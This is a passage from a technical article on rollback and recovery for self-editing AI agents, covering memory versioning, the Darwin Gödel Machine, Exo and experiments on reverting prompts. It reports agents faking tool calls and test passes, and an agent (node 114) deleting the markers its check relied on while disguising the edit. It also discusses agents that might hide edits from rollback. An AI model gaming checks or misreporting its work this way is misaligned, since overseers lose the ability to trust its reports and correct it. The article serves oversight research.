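| Allergy | Recorded | Recorded | Missing |
| New accountant | Recorded | Recorded | Missing |

Rolling back only the fact leaves it in conflict with the summary. If the agent uses the summary to schedule calls, nothing improves for Maya, but anyone who checks the fact will think the problem is solved. Restoring the whole store removes the contradiction but also loses the record of the allergy, which could be a more serious error than the one it repairs.

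Two features of Google's service reduce the first problem. When one request changes several memories, the response lists the previous revision of each, so a developer who has kept the response can roll them all back. Developers can also label revisions with the conversation they came from. In Maya's case, though, a separate job rewrote the summary from the stored fact, so the response to the first request wouldn't list the summary's previous revision, and the new revision would have her conversation's label only if the job had copied it.

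The history can also expire. Google deletes revisions after 365 days by default, and developers can shorten that period or turn revisions off, even for a single request. When a memory is deleted, its revisions remain available for only 48 hours. If the agent had deleted the Boston entry on 2 June and created a new one for Denver, the old entry would have become unrecoverable on 4 June, five days before Maya noticed anything.

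Letta's repository allows a repair between these two extremes. Maya could search the history for "Denver", find the commits that changed the fact and the summary, and revert both while keeping the allergy and the accountant. She could also open the version of 1 June in a separate folder, compare it with the current memory, and copy over only what she wants. ChronoMem doesn't offer this comparison because it has a single line of versions with no branches.

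This works in the example because both bad entries contain the word "Denver". If the agent had also worked out from the time difference, and noted, "Don't call Maya before 11 a.m. Eastern", a search for the city would miss that entry. Finding such entries requires provenance, a record of what the agent used to write each one. Systems that remove memories derived from a bad one depend on this record.

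### What stays outside the store

Neither Letta nor ChronoMem erases the conversation in which the mistake happened. Letta stores conversations apart from the memory repository, and an agent can have several open conversations that share the same memory. After Maya restores her files, the message about Denver is still in the open conversation, and the agent can also find it by searching old messages. The dreaming process could reread that conversation and write the same false entry again. Maya could reduce this risk by turning dreaming off before the restore or by correcting the misunderstanding in the conversation.

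ChronoMem restores long-term memory but not the session, which holds the current conversation and its temporary data. ADK has a separate function for rewinding the session. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, this function leaves data that belongs to the user or the whole application unchanged. To return the memory and the session to the same point, a developer has to run both operations. Neither affects outside services, so the invitations that Maya's agent sent for the wrong hour remain in other people's calendars.

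## Keeping every earlier agent: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Exo

Letta and ChronoMem save versions of an agent's memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, saves whole agents. Each time an agent rewrites its own code, the system stores the result as a new agent and keeps the old one. Exo, from November 2026, is closer to the products in the earlier sections. Its single agent rewrites its own scaffold while it works, and a separate program decides whether each new version takes over.

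### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which can run shell commands and view or overwrite files. It then repeats these steps:

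1. It chooses a parent from the archive, a stored collection of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement by editing a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
5. If the child can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its score. The parent stays there too.

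The language model's weights never change, so every self-edit is a change to the scaffold. The main experiment had 80 rounds with two parents in each, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The system chooses parents at random, but not with equal chances. Each agent gets a weight based on its test score (from 0 to 1) and the number of its children that can still edit code:

```
s = 1 / (1 + exp(-10 × (score - 0.5)))
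h = 1 / (1 + working children)
weight = s × h
```

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The factor s is larger for agents with higher scores, and h is larger for agents with fewer working children. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One scores 50% and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.100. Another scores 30% and has none, for a weight of 0.119. The third scores 20% and has one, for a weight of 0.024. Their chances are 41%, 49% and 10%, so the system is most likely to choose the agent that scored 30%. Every agent has some chance of selection except one with a perfect score, which can't become a parent.

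### Why the system keeps weaker agents

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues, while the first agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The comparison with simpler versions of the system is more useful here. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of 50 tasks:

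| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system barely progressed, because one bad edit makes every later improvement harder. It also did worse when it always chose the best agent as the parent, because a weaker agent can lead to a better one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

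The archive was therefore part of the search method from the start. It keeps old agents because they may be useful parents, whether or not they are safe to run. It can still serve as a safeguard, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues write that their record of code changes and test results makes rollback and later analysis possible. They also ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with time limits and limited network access, and didn't use the agents for real work. They found no malicious behaviour, but they warn users of their published code that code the agents write "may still behave destructively".

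### The agent that removed the markers

The agents sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its output without calling the tool. In one example, the model reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these false logs then became part of the agent's context, so the agent went on as if it had tested its changes.

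The researchers ran the system again with the new goal of stopping the false tool calls. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents, because agents that could read these functions gamed the score more often.

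After 150 rounds, an agent called node 96 had scored 1.67 out of 2. The edits in its line of descent included improvements to the logging and attempts to prevent false tool calls, such as by deleting them from the text. Node 114 had a perfect score after only two edits, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the markers that the check looked for, despite instructions not to change them. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which makes the change sound like routine tidying.

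Sakana AI says the stored lineage let the team catch this quickly, which is plausible because comparing node 114 with its parent shows the deleted lines. But someone still had to read the code, and nothing in the score looked suspicious. Anyone using the scores to decide which agent to restore would have chosen node 114 over node 96. Hiding the checking functions better wouldn't have helped much, since they relied on evidence produced by code the agent could edit.

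*SpecBench* (2026), which measures how coding agents game their tests, describes the same problem, in which a single edit can pass the unit tests and still violate the intent of the specification.

### A flaw that enters in the third generation

An invented family tree shows what an archive can and can't repair. Agent A is the starting agent, and each agent's test score follows its name:

```
Generation:  0       1       2       3       4       5

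             A 20% ─ B 28% ─ D 35% ─ F 44% ─ H 47% ─ J 50%
               │                       └──── I 41%
               └──── C 24% ─ E 30% ─ G 33%
```

F's edit introduces a flaw that makes F report that the tests passed when a test run takes too long. This saves time, so F finishes more tasks before the time limit and its score goes up. H, I and J inherit the code. The operator uses J for real work and eventually discovers that it has been reporting passes for tests it never completed.

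The lineage helps her find where the flaw began. She can search the agents between A and J by the same halving method as `git bisect`, and then read F's diff. Going back one version doesn't help, because H has the flaw too, as do all four of the highest-scoring agents. The best agent without it is D, and restoring D lowers the score from 50% to 35%. Part of those lost 15 points may have been real improvement by H and J.

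She could try to keep that improvement by reversing only F's edit inside J, as with `git revert`. But H and J may have built on the code that F changed, so the result would be a new, untested program that she would have to treat like any other child.

Restoring D also doesn't change the search. If she restarts it with the archive unchanged, there is about a 73% chance that the next parent will be F, H, I or J. She has to exclude all four from breeding, but she should keep their files as evidence. The system can't exclude them on its own, because its selection formula uses scores and numbers of children and has no field for a known flaw.

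All of this depends on the archive containing an agent without the flaw. If A had the flaw from the beginning, or if it came from the language model that all the agents share, there would be no unaffected ancestor to return to. The false tool calls are an example of the second case, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to produce them when its context was very long.

### Old scores and new conditions

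A change can also be harmless when the system tests it and become a flaw later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), using programs that must check permission before they act. A language model repeatedly edited the programs to make them more efficient. After one edit, a program saves the result of a permission check and repeats the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This program passes every test. But when the service later introduces delegated permissions, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token, the program continues to act after its permission has ended. The first program in the line, called the founder, stays correct because it checks permission every time.

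The researchers built 48 histories of this kind with the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. In 22 of them, choosing by the stored scores kept an unsafe program in use through round 100, the last, even though the archive also held a correct one. When the stored programs were retested under the new conditions before one was chosen, all 48 choices were correct on the main tests. Six were still unsafe on a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, so retesting can miss failures that the tests don't cover.

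In a related experiment with 72 histories, retesting only the parents left 22 unsafe programs in use. Retesting the program about to run left none on the main tests, even when some parents were unsafe.

Detecting a failure didn't always fix it, either. Many systems keep the current program when a proposed replacement fails its tests. If the current program has also failed, this rule keeps a program in use that is known to be unsafe. An alternative rule returns to the founder when everything else fails. In the 14 cases where the current program and both proposals failed, returning to the founder always restored safety, while keeping the current program never did.

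The family tree's operator also has to choose which agent to repair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had failed and had three older or smaller models repair them over six rounds. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed programs, compared with one when they had edited the founder instead. The difference came largely from one model, Qwen3 Coder, and newer models left fewer failures, but the result still suggests starting from D and adding back what was good in H and J.

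The safest rules in the study reduced performance only slightly. One of them, validated rollback, restores a stored program only if it passes the current tests, and stops the agent if none does. In the main study it ended with fully correct programs whose running costs were over 43% lower than the founder's, not counting the cost of testing. The tasks were small, and the study had a founder known to be correct and tests written for the purpose, both of which a person with an ordinary agent may lack.

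### What later systems changed

Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly keep the archive and change how the search uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this as a measure of a whole branch of the family tree. Scoring agents this way could make an inherited flaw harder to remove, because F would get credit for the high scores of H and J, which have the same flaw.

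*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure editable. People wrote the step that proposes each change in the original system, and no agent could alter it. Agents in the new system can rewrite both how they solve tasks and how they produce the next agent. The new system did about as well as the original on coding tasks. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, it scored 71%, compared with zero for the original and 59% for a version that people had adapted by hand, though the difference from the adapted version wasn't statistically significant. The agents couldn't change the evaluation, and in the main experiments they couldn't change how parents were chosen.

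This design makes lineage less reliable for tracing flaws. The part of a hyperagent that writes new agents has access to the whole archive, so a child of G could copy F's shortcut without being descended from F. An operator who excluded only F's descendants would miss that child. The researchers also moved evolved agents into new runs to see whether their methods carried over. If a moved agent has a flaw, its clean ancestors are in the earlier run's archive, so the operator needs both archives to find them.

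The evaluators in the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolve along with the agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), which reports that the team considers the work preliminary. Scores from early and late rounds may therefore measure different things, so neither is a safe basis for choosing a version to restore. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can decide which changes to keep without testing each candidate on tasks. An archive built this way could still record each agent's ancestry, but it would give an operator less evidence about which ancestor works.

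### Exo: replacing the scaffold during a task

Testing every child on a benchmark requires tasks with known answers, which many teams don't have. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves its scaffold during ordinary work instead. In one run of a game based on RuneScape, the agent edited itself sixteen times. For example, it built a fighting tool and later revised it to skip unreachable targets and retreat earlier.

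Editing a running agent has two dangers that the archive method largely avoids. A bad edit can disable the agent that would have to repair it, and it can erase the history that would show what went wrong. Exo therefore splits the agent into an executor and a protected layer. The executor contains everything the agent may edit, including its prompts, its tools, the way it uses memory and the code that calls the model. The protected layer holds the history, stored files, credentials, sandbox access and the guardian, a program that controls which executor runs.

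An edit takes effect in these steps:

1. The agent edits the executor's source code, which it can reach from its sandbox, with the same tools it uses for other work.
2. It asks the guardian to replace the running executor.
3. The guardian builds the new version and checks it.
4. If the check succeeds, the guardian activates the new version. Otherwise the old one stays in place.
5. The protected layer adds the request and its outcome to the history, and the task continues.

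Krentsel and colleagues write the agent's state at step t as (d, e, π), where d is the stored data, e is the sandbox and π is the active executor. Replacing π doesn't change e, and it changes d only by adding to the history. The history must also be append-only. Each step's history has to begin with the complete history from the step before, so the agent can add records but can't delete or rewrite them.

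### Rolling back one part at a time

Because the three parts are separate, a person can restore one without the others.

| Part restored | What comes back | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | Earlier prompts, tools and control code, once the guardian accepts them | History, memory and sandbox |
| Agent state | Earlier versions of stored files, or a new branch of the history from an earlier event | Executor, sandbox and the original history |
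| Sandbox | Files and installed software from a snapshot | Executor, history and memory |

Suppose an agent spends a day repairing a web service. At noon it edits its log-reading tool to save money, and the new version leaves out warnings. By three o'clock it has fixed two faults and recorded in its memory that the database is healthy. Then the operator notices that the warnings are missing. If she had only a snapshot of the whole agent from noon, restoring it would undo both repairs. In Exo she can restore the executor alone and keep the repairs.

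But the note about the database also survives, and the agent wrote it without seeing the warnings, so she has to restore the memory file as well or correct the note. Restoring parts separately can also produce a combination that has never run before. For instance, the noon executor may not be able to read a memory file that a later version reorganised. Krentsel and colleagues don't report a test of such combinations. Their experiments measure cost and task success. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the agent passed as many new tasks as a version that couldn't edit itself, at 61% lower cost. This result supports letting agents edit themselves, but it doesn't show that people can reverse a bad edit.

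### What the guardian checks

By default, the guardian checks only that the new executor builds, meaning the code can be turned into a program that starts. The noon edit in the example would pass, and so would an edit that removed a safety instruction from the prompt. The guardian also doesn't require a tested way to undo the edit, though some systems covered later do.

When the guardian rejects a replacement, the current executor keeps running, which is the weakness that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found. If that executor is faulty and the proposed repair doesn't build, the fault continues until someone restores an older version. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stricter guardians that could have a model inspect the change, test it in a copy of the environment, or ask a person to approve it. The last option would again require prior approval, at a step the agent can't skip.

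The paper's appendix proves, under stated assumptions, that the history survives any number of self-edits. Every change to the history must go through the protected layer, but the configuration that developers use for testing doesn't enforce this. Someone with direct access to the storage could also delete records. These conditions matter more if an agent has a reason to protect its own edits, a possibility discussed later.

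An append-only history also can't guarantee that new records are accurate. Node 114 changed the code that produced later records without altering any old ones, and an executor in Exo can change how its tools report their results.

The appendix lists further limits on recovery. If an executor builds successfully but then hangs, something outside it must have the authority to stop it and start another version. Preserving the history doesn't provide that authority. The contents of sandbox snapshots depend on the software that makes them. Docker's, for example, omit the memory of running programs and any source code stored on the host machine. As with Letta and ChronoMem, restoring the executor or the sandbox doesn't reverse external effects.

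## Does restoring the old text restore the old behaviour? Two experiments

People usually restore an old instruction file to make the agent behave as it did before. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether this works. Tallam restored an agent's original self-description, and about two-thirds of the changed behaviour remained. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, restored an agent's original prompt and found no difference from the original agent beyond the ordinary variation between runs.

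### Reverting a self-description after memories have formed

Tallam uses the name "ratchet problem" for the risk that memories shaped by an edited self-description outlast its removal.

The experiment used two self-descriptions. Under the baseline, the agent was to be careful and thorough, spell out trade-offs when the stakes were high, and be open about what it didn't know. Under the edited version, it was to be concise and decisive, prefer a next step over a long explanation, and leave out nearly all caveats. To create memories, Tallam sent the agent five messages from an imaginary team. In one, the team asked for the most actionable next step with few caveats. In another, they asked the agent to remember that speed and momentum matter more than completeness in a first response. The scaffold selected which of these interactions to store.

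Tallam then compared four conditions:

1. Control: the baseline description and no memories.
2. Edit only: the edited description and no memories.
3. Edit and memory: the edited description, with the memories that had accumulated under it.
4. Reverted: the baseline description again, with those memories still in place.

In each condition the agent gave advice on five problems with missing information:

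- whether to roll out a security patch that might break a large customer's custom software
- how to handle an odd payment request that is too small to trigger the usual review
- what to tell a customer about a possible data exposure
- whether to approve a contract with one vague clause before the end of the quarter
- whether to release a lightly tested fix for a live service

GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, and a larger model, GPT-4.1, scored them from 1 to 7 on five scales. The main scale, trait strength, measures how closely an answer fits the decisive style of the edited description.

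| Condition | Trait strength | Action bias | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

After the revert, the agent's answers no longer matched its self-description. They were much less careful than the restored file suggested.

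Tallam summarises the result as a hysteresis ratio. Hysteresis is a term from magnetism for a system whose state depends on its history as well as its current setting. Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, apply it to agents whose memory space shrinks to a quarter and then returns to full size. Four existing methods of managing memory recovered only 71% to 89% of their earlier performance, because they hadn't kept what they needed to rebuild the lost entries. Tallam's ratio divides the change that remains after the revert by the change before it:

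```
hysteresis ratio = (reverted - control) / (edit and memory - control)
                 = (5.4 - 2.0) / (7.0 - 2.0)
                 = 3.4 / 5.0
                 = 0.68
```

A ratio of 0 would mean the revert fully restored the old behaviour, and 1 would mean it had no effect. The same calculation gives 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the figure depends a good deal on which scale is used. Trait strength also reached the top of its scale with the edit alone, so it could not show any further effect of the memories. If the true shift was larger than the scale could show, 0.68 is too high.

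Every average in the table is a multiple of 0.2, as the average of five whole-number scores would be, so each condition was probably scored on one answer per task. Tallam reports no confidence intervals for these scores and calls the result preliminary. A gap of 3.4 points on a seven-point scale is still large, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

### What the memories contained

The reverted agent differs from the control only in having memories, so apart from chance, the memories must explain the gap. It is much less clear that the edit explains it, because the memories came from five requests by the team, and an agent with the baseline description could have received and stored the same requests. Without testing such an agent, nobody can tell how much of the 5.4 comes from the edited description and how much from the team's requests.

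The edit may have contributed. The agent was working under the edited description when the scaffold selected what to store, and the stored interactions may have included the agent's own terse answers. But the experiment can't separate the edit's effect from the effect of the requests.

An agent might also be right to follow those requests. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether an agent knows a user's stored preference and whether it acts on that preference, and treats action as the purpose of personalisation. By that standard, the reverted agent did well when it kept its advice short. Tallam's control had had no contact with the team, so a rollback that fully restored the control's behaviour would also have made the agent ignore its users' requests.

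That defence has limits, because the baseline description tells the agent not to gain speed by missing important uncertainty, and the team asked it to compress uncertainty, not to leave it out. An agent could satisfy both by opening with the next step and then saying in one sentence what it doesn't know. The fall in the score for awareness of uncertainty, from 7.0 to 4.0, suggests that the reverted agent said less than this. However, the judge gave higher scores for more explicit treatment of uncertainty, so it may have marked down even a good short answer.

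Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, offer a clearer way to identify preferences that an agent misapplies. They stored preferences from a user's private life and then gave the agent professional tasks. In one case, the user's habit of skimming novels led the agent to choose a quick validation instead of a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue. As a control, they used neutral memories of similar length and format. Across eight models, the preferences pushed 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for the neutral memories. They selected the scenarios for strong effects, so these figures are worst cases.

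Dabas and colleagues also found that memory software often stores a preference as a general instruction, without its context. This could explain how a wish for quick answers comes to affect advice about a data breach. The finding doesn't show that Tallam's agent made this mistake, because the agent's memories were about the team it was advising. But a neutral-memory condition in Tallam's experiment would have shown how much of the shift came from the team's requests and how much from having any memories at all.

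### A pilot without a judge

Tallam then ran a pilot on models from two families, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered ten security questions three times in each of the four conditions, which gave 240 answers. A program, rather than a model judge, measured how far each answer was from the control answer to the same question, by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other and by comparing their embeddings.

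Measured by embeddings, the hysteresis ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini (95% interval 0.72 to 0.85) and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.74 to 0.85). Measured by character changes, it was above 0.9 for both models, but Tallam gives that measure less weight because it is sensitive to answer length. Before the run, Tallam had set a threshold of 0.30 for the lower end of the interval, and every result exceeded it.

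The pilot's numbers are weaker evidence about rollback than they appear. Its memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers written in advance, so the edited description did not affect its contents. Given the same 50 items, an agent that had never been edited would have received the same input as the reverted agent. The pilot therefore measures how much those items change a model's answers. On GPT-4o mini, the average answer was 1,580 characters long in the control and 575 after the revert, plausibly because the items gave the model examples of short answers.

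The comparison also doesn't allow for ordinary variation. Tallam compared each control answer with itself, so the control's drift is zero by definition, but a model can give two equally good answers in different words. Suppose two control answers to the same question typically differed by 0.10 on the embedding measure. The average drift on GPT-4o mini was 0.196 with the edit and the memory, and 0.149 after the revert. Subtracting 0.10 from each would leave 0.096 and 0.049, and the ratio would fall to about 0.51.

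Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish lasting influence from a model's general sensitivity to changed input. A planned study of 2,700 answers adds one condition with irrelevant filler text of the same length and another that restores the description and clears the memory. Tallam points out that the second condition gives the model exactly the same input as the control, so any remaining difference can only be random.

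### How Wang and Qi measured a rollback

Wang and Qi edited only an agent's prompt, so when they restored the old prompt, they restored everything that had changed. Their employer, Uniphore, runs a platform that repairs its own agents. The platform reads records of failed conversations, proposes a change, and deploys it if a verifier approves. The verifier can be an ordinary program or a language model. For example, if the records show an airline agent cancelling bookings without asking, the platform might add "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's prompt.

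Their experiments used *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can read and change records in a mock company database while following the company's policy. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Wang and Qi counted a task as passed if the database ended in the correct state and the agent had told the customer any information the task required.

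They define four measures:

- Re-approval (g) is 0 if someone kept the old version, so that undoing the change only means writing it back. It is 1 if the platform has to produce a new undo and get the verifier to approve it.
- Restoration fidelity (ρ) is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- Blast radius (β) is the share of tasks whose outcome differs from the original agent's while the change is live.
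- Verifier strength (σ) is the agreement between the verifier and a trusted reference check, from -1 to 1.

Suppose an agent is tested on ten tasks and passes tasks 1 to 6. After an edit, it passes tasks 1 to 5 and task 7. It still passes six tasks, but two of the ten outcomes have changed, so the blast radius is 0.2. After the undo, it passes tasks 1 to 6 and task 8. Nine of the ten outcomes are the same as at the start, so the restoration fidelity is 0.9.

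Verifier strength uses a standard statistic, the Matthews correlation:

```
σ = (a × b - c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

a = both the verifier and the reference pass the conversation
b = both fail it
c = only the verifier passes it (false approval)
d = only the reference passes it (false rejection)
```

In one test, a language model judged 80 airline conversations. It agreed with the reference on 30 passes and 38 failures, and made 4 false approvals and 8 false rejections. Its strength, σ, was therefore (30 × 38 - 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46), or 0.70. The judge was right in 85% of cases, but a verifier that rejected everything would have been right in 42 cases, or 53%, with a σ of 0. The 95% interval for the judge's σ is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00, because its errors came from only three tasks.

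### A noise floor from an unchanged agent

The agent and the simulated customer can both respond differently each time, so some outcomes change even when nobody has edited anything. Wang and Qi measured this by running the unchanged agent twice. The two runs had a fidelity of 0.95 (interval 0.89 to 1.00) on the 20 test tasks and an apparent blast radius of 0.08 (0.02 to 0.16) on all 50 tasks. These values are the noise floor. Only differences beyond them count as effects of an edit or an undo, so a fidelity of 0.95 after a rollback would not show a loss.

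| Comparison | Measured value | Noise floor | Difference from floor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity after restoring a stored copy, 20 tasks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 (-0.04 to 0.04) |
| Fidelity after three regenerated undos, 30 tasks | 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90 | 0.98 | -0.16 (-0.27 to -0.07) |
| Blast radius of three live edits, 50 tasks | 0.24, 0.28 and 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |

The result for the stored copy should be expected, because the restored agent had the same prompt, model and tools as the original. Wang and Qi present the test as a control for the other comparisons. It confirms that the measurement works and that any loss on these tasks is small, but a change that shows up in one conversation out of 500 could still go unnoticed in a test of 20 tasks.

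For the regenerated undos, the researchers hid the old prompt and asked the program that writes the changes to undo the edit without it. All three attempts produced an agent measurably different from the original. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the three undos were close rewrites of one another and the researchers compared the agents on tasks that the program had also used to develop its changes. If Rathbun's operator kept no history of SOUL.md, he too could only have repaired the file by rewriting it.

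The verifier rejected all three undos because the agent passed only 52% to 57% of the tasks after them, compared with 62% with the original prompt. That gap could be due to chance, but the outcomes of individual tasks had clearly changed. An undo can therefore bring the success rate most of the way back and still leave the agent noticeably different.

The three edits themselves had a similar effect while they were live. All had passed the verifier, and together they changed 38 of 150 outcomes, where noise alone would account for about 12. Tasks went from pass to fail 20 times and from fail to pass 18 times, so the average success rate barely changed. An operator who watched only that rate would have had no reason to roll anything back. In a real airline, each changed outcome would affect a customer, and a later rollback would not repair it. Wang and Qi call the blast radius a lower bound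 because it covers only the tasks they tested.

### When a change may go live without a person

Wang and Qi propose this rule:

```
Deploy without human sign-off only if g = 0 and σ ≥ σ_min
```

The platform must have kept the old version, and the verifier's measured strength must reach a minimum, σ_min. If either quantity is unknown, the platform refuses the change and records why, so a person can decide. Wang and Qi argue that neither condition can make up for the other. Even a strong verifier sometimes approves a bad change, which could be permanent without a stored copy. If the verifier is useless, the platform could keep replacing one bad version with another, even with a stored copy.

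Under this rule, a saved version replaces the person's approval, but a program still has to approve every change before it takes effect. The rule is stricter than the default in Hermes Agent, which writes memories to disk after only basic checks. Unlike some systems covered later, the rule doesn't require the platform to test the undo before accepting an edit.

On Uniphore's platform, the rule lets edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills go live without human approval. Weight updates need sign-off, even though the platform keeps the previous version, because a language model judges them and Wang and Qi had found that such a judge can fail without warning. This judge scores the diversity of a training set before the platform fine-tunes a model, and it should give a lower score when a few tasks supply most of the examples. The researchers tested it on sets built from three tasks, raising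 the largest task's share from a third to 83%. The score was 0.250 in all 40 runs, the same as when they removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt.

They then varied the judge model, the instructions and the type of agent. In 9 of 37 configurations, the score was the same at every level of imbalance, and the software reported no error. All nine used the production judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't show that this model is worse. It is more convincing that two larger models responded to the imbalance when given identical inputs.

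The failure was narrower than Wang and Qi's warning that a gate can look healthy "while approving anything". With training sets built from six tasks instead of three, the production judge's score fell from 0.938 to 0.371 as the imbalance grew. It could do the job in one setup and not in another, so one successful test doesn't establish that a verifier works everywhere. Wang and Qi recommend two checks:

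1. Remove the information that the verifier is supposed to judge, and see whether its score changes.
2. Confirm that technical settings take effect. Three of theirs didn't, including a required output format that the company's own software dropped before the request reached the model.

A more precise instruction also helped. When the researchers told the judge to give a set at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of its examples, it did so in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it never scored the same sets that low.

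The evidence for a minimum strength is weaker. To create verifiers of known strength, the researchers randomly reversed some of the reference verdicts and had each verifier choose among eight candidate prompts. On average, the prompt chosen by a verifier with random verdicts had a pass rate on the test tasks 6.7 percentage points lower than the prompt a perfect verifier would have chosen. The trend was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a second set of tasks about retail customers showed no trend. Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. They also couldn't derive a general value for σ_min, so each platform would have to work out its own.

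They tested the full procedure only on prompt edits. They derived the permission for tool and skill edits from the definitions, and they didn't test weight updates at all. Restoring saved weights should be as exact as restoring a saved prompt if nothing else has changed, but they didn't measure this.

Uniphore has an interest in a rule that lets its platform make more changes without the company paying reviewers. The authors built the platform and then applied the rule to it, and no outside group has tested the rule there. But they published faults in their own product and reported the result that did not support their case.

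The study also excludes adversarial and misaligned agents and deals only with ordinary mistakes. An agent that wanted to preserve an edit could behave normally on the test tasks, or save a copy of the edit somewhere the rollback doesn't reach. High restoration fidelity wouldn't rule out either possibility.

### What each experiment restored

The results are compatible because the researchers restored different shares of what had changed.

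| | Tallam's first experiment | Wang and Qi's stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed before the rollback | Self-description and memory | Prompt |
| Restored | Self-description | Prompt |
| Still changed afterwards | Memory | Nothing |
| Measure of behaviour | A model's scores for the style of advice | Pass or fail on airline tasks |
| Result | About two-thirds of the shift remained | No difference beyond noise |

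A model's answers depend on its weights and on everything in its input. Wang and Qi restored the entire input, so the old behaviour returned, whereas Tallam restored only part of it and the rest kept influencing the answers. If Tallam had also cleared the memories, the agent should have behaved like the control. If Wang and Qi's agent had taken notes between conversations while the bad prompt was live, restoring the prompt would probably have left it below the noise floor. Neither study tested the other's condition, so this explanation is an inference, though it follows closely from how the models work.

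The two experiments also measured different things. An agent can give blunter answers and still leave the airline's database in the correct state, so a pass-or-fail test could miss the kind of drift that Tallam found.

Keeping the old instruction file therefore isn't enough to make an edit reversible, in Wang and Qi's sense, for an agent with a memory store. Their description of an agent includes its weights, prompt, tools and skills, but not its memory. For an OpenClaw or Letta agent, their rule should set g to 0 only if someone has also kept an earlier version of everything the agent could write to while the edit was live. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a similar list of what a rollback should cover, including summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions and cached plans. It adds that a rollback is complete only for the affected items that someone has found.

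This matters for skills because Uniphore's rule lets skill edits through without human approval. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could see all its earlier skills when it wrote new ones after each round of tasks. Its success rate reached 62.3% in the third round, when it had 105 skills, but fell to 50.0% by the fifth, when it had 179. Deleting eight harmful skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Deleting those eight and every skill derived from them recovered 6.7 points.

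Shang and colleagues at Tencent conclude that the damage is structurally irreversible and that checks must come before a skill enters use. But they tested only deleting skills from the damaged collection, not restoring the collection as it stood after the third round. Restoring it would have given the model the same skills it had when it scored 62.3%, so by the reasoning above its success rate should have returned to about that level. It would also have removed any useful skills from the last two rounds. Their figures are rough, because with 50 tasks the confidence interval around each round's score is about 30 points wide.

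To check whether a rollback worked, an operator can adapt Wang and Qi's method. She saves the agent with its memory, runs a copy twice on a fixed set of tasks, and uses the difference between the runs as the noise floor. After the rollback, she runs the same tasks again and compares the results task by task, because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others in the overall success rate. If the difference is clearly larger than the noise floor, something outside the restored text may still be influencing the agent. Running every test on a copy keeps the test conversations out of the agent's real memory. She also needs enough tasks. Wang and Qi found 20 too few for a stable estimate of the blast radius, so they moved to 50 and ran each one four times.

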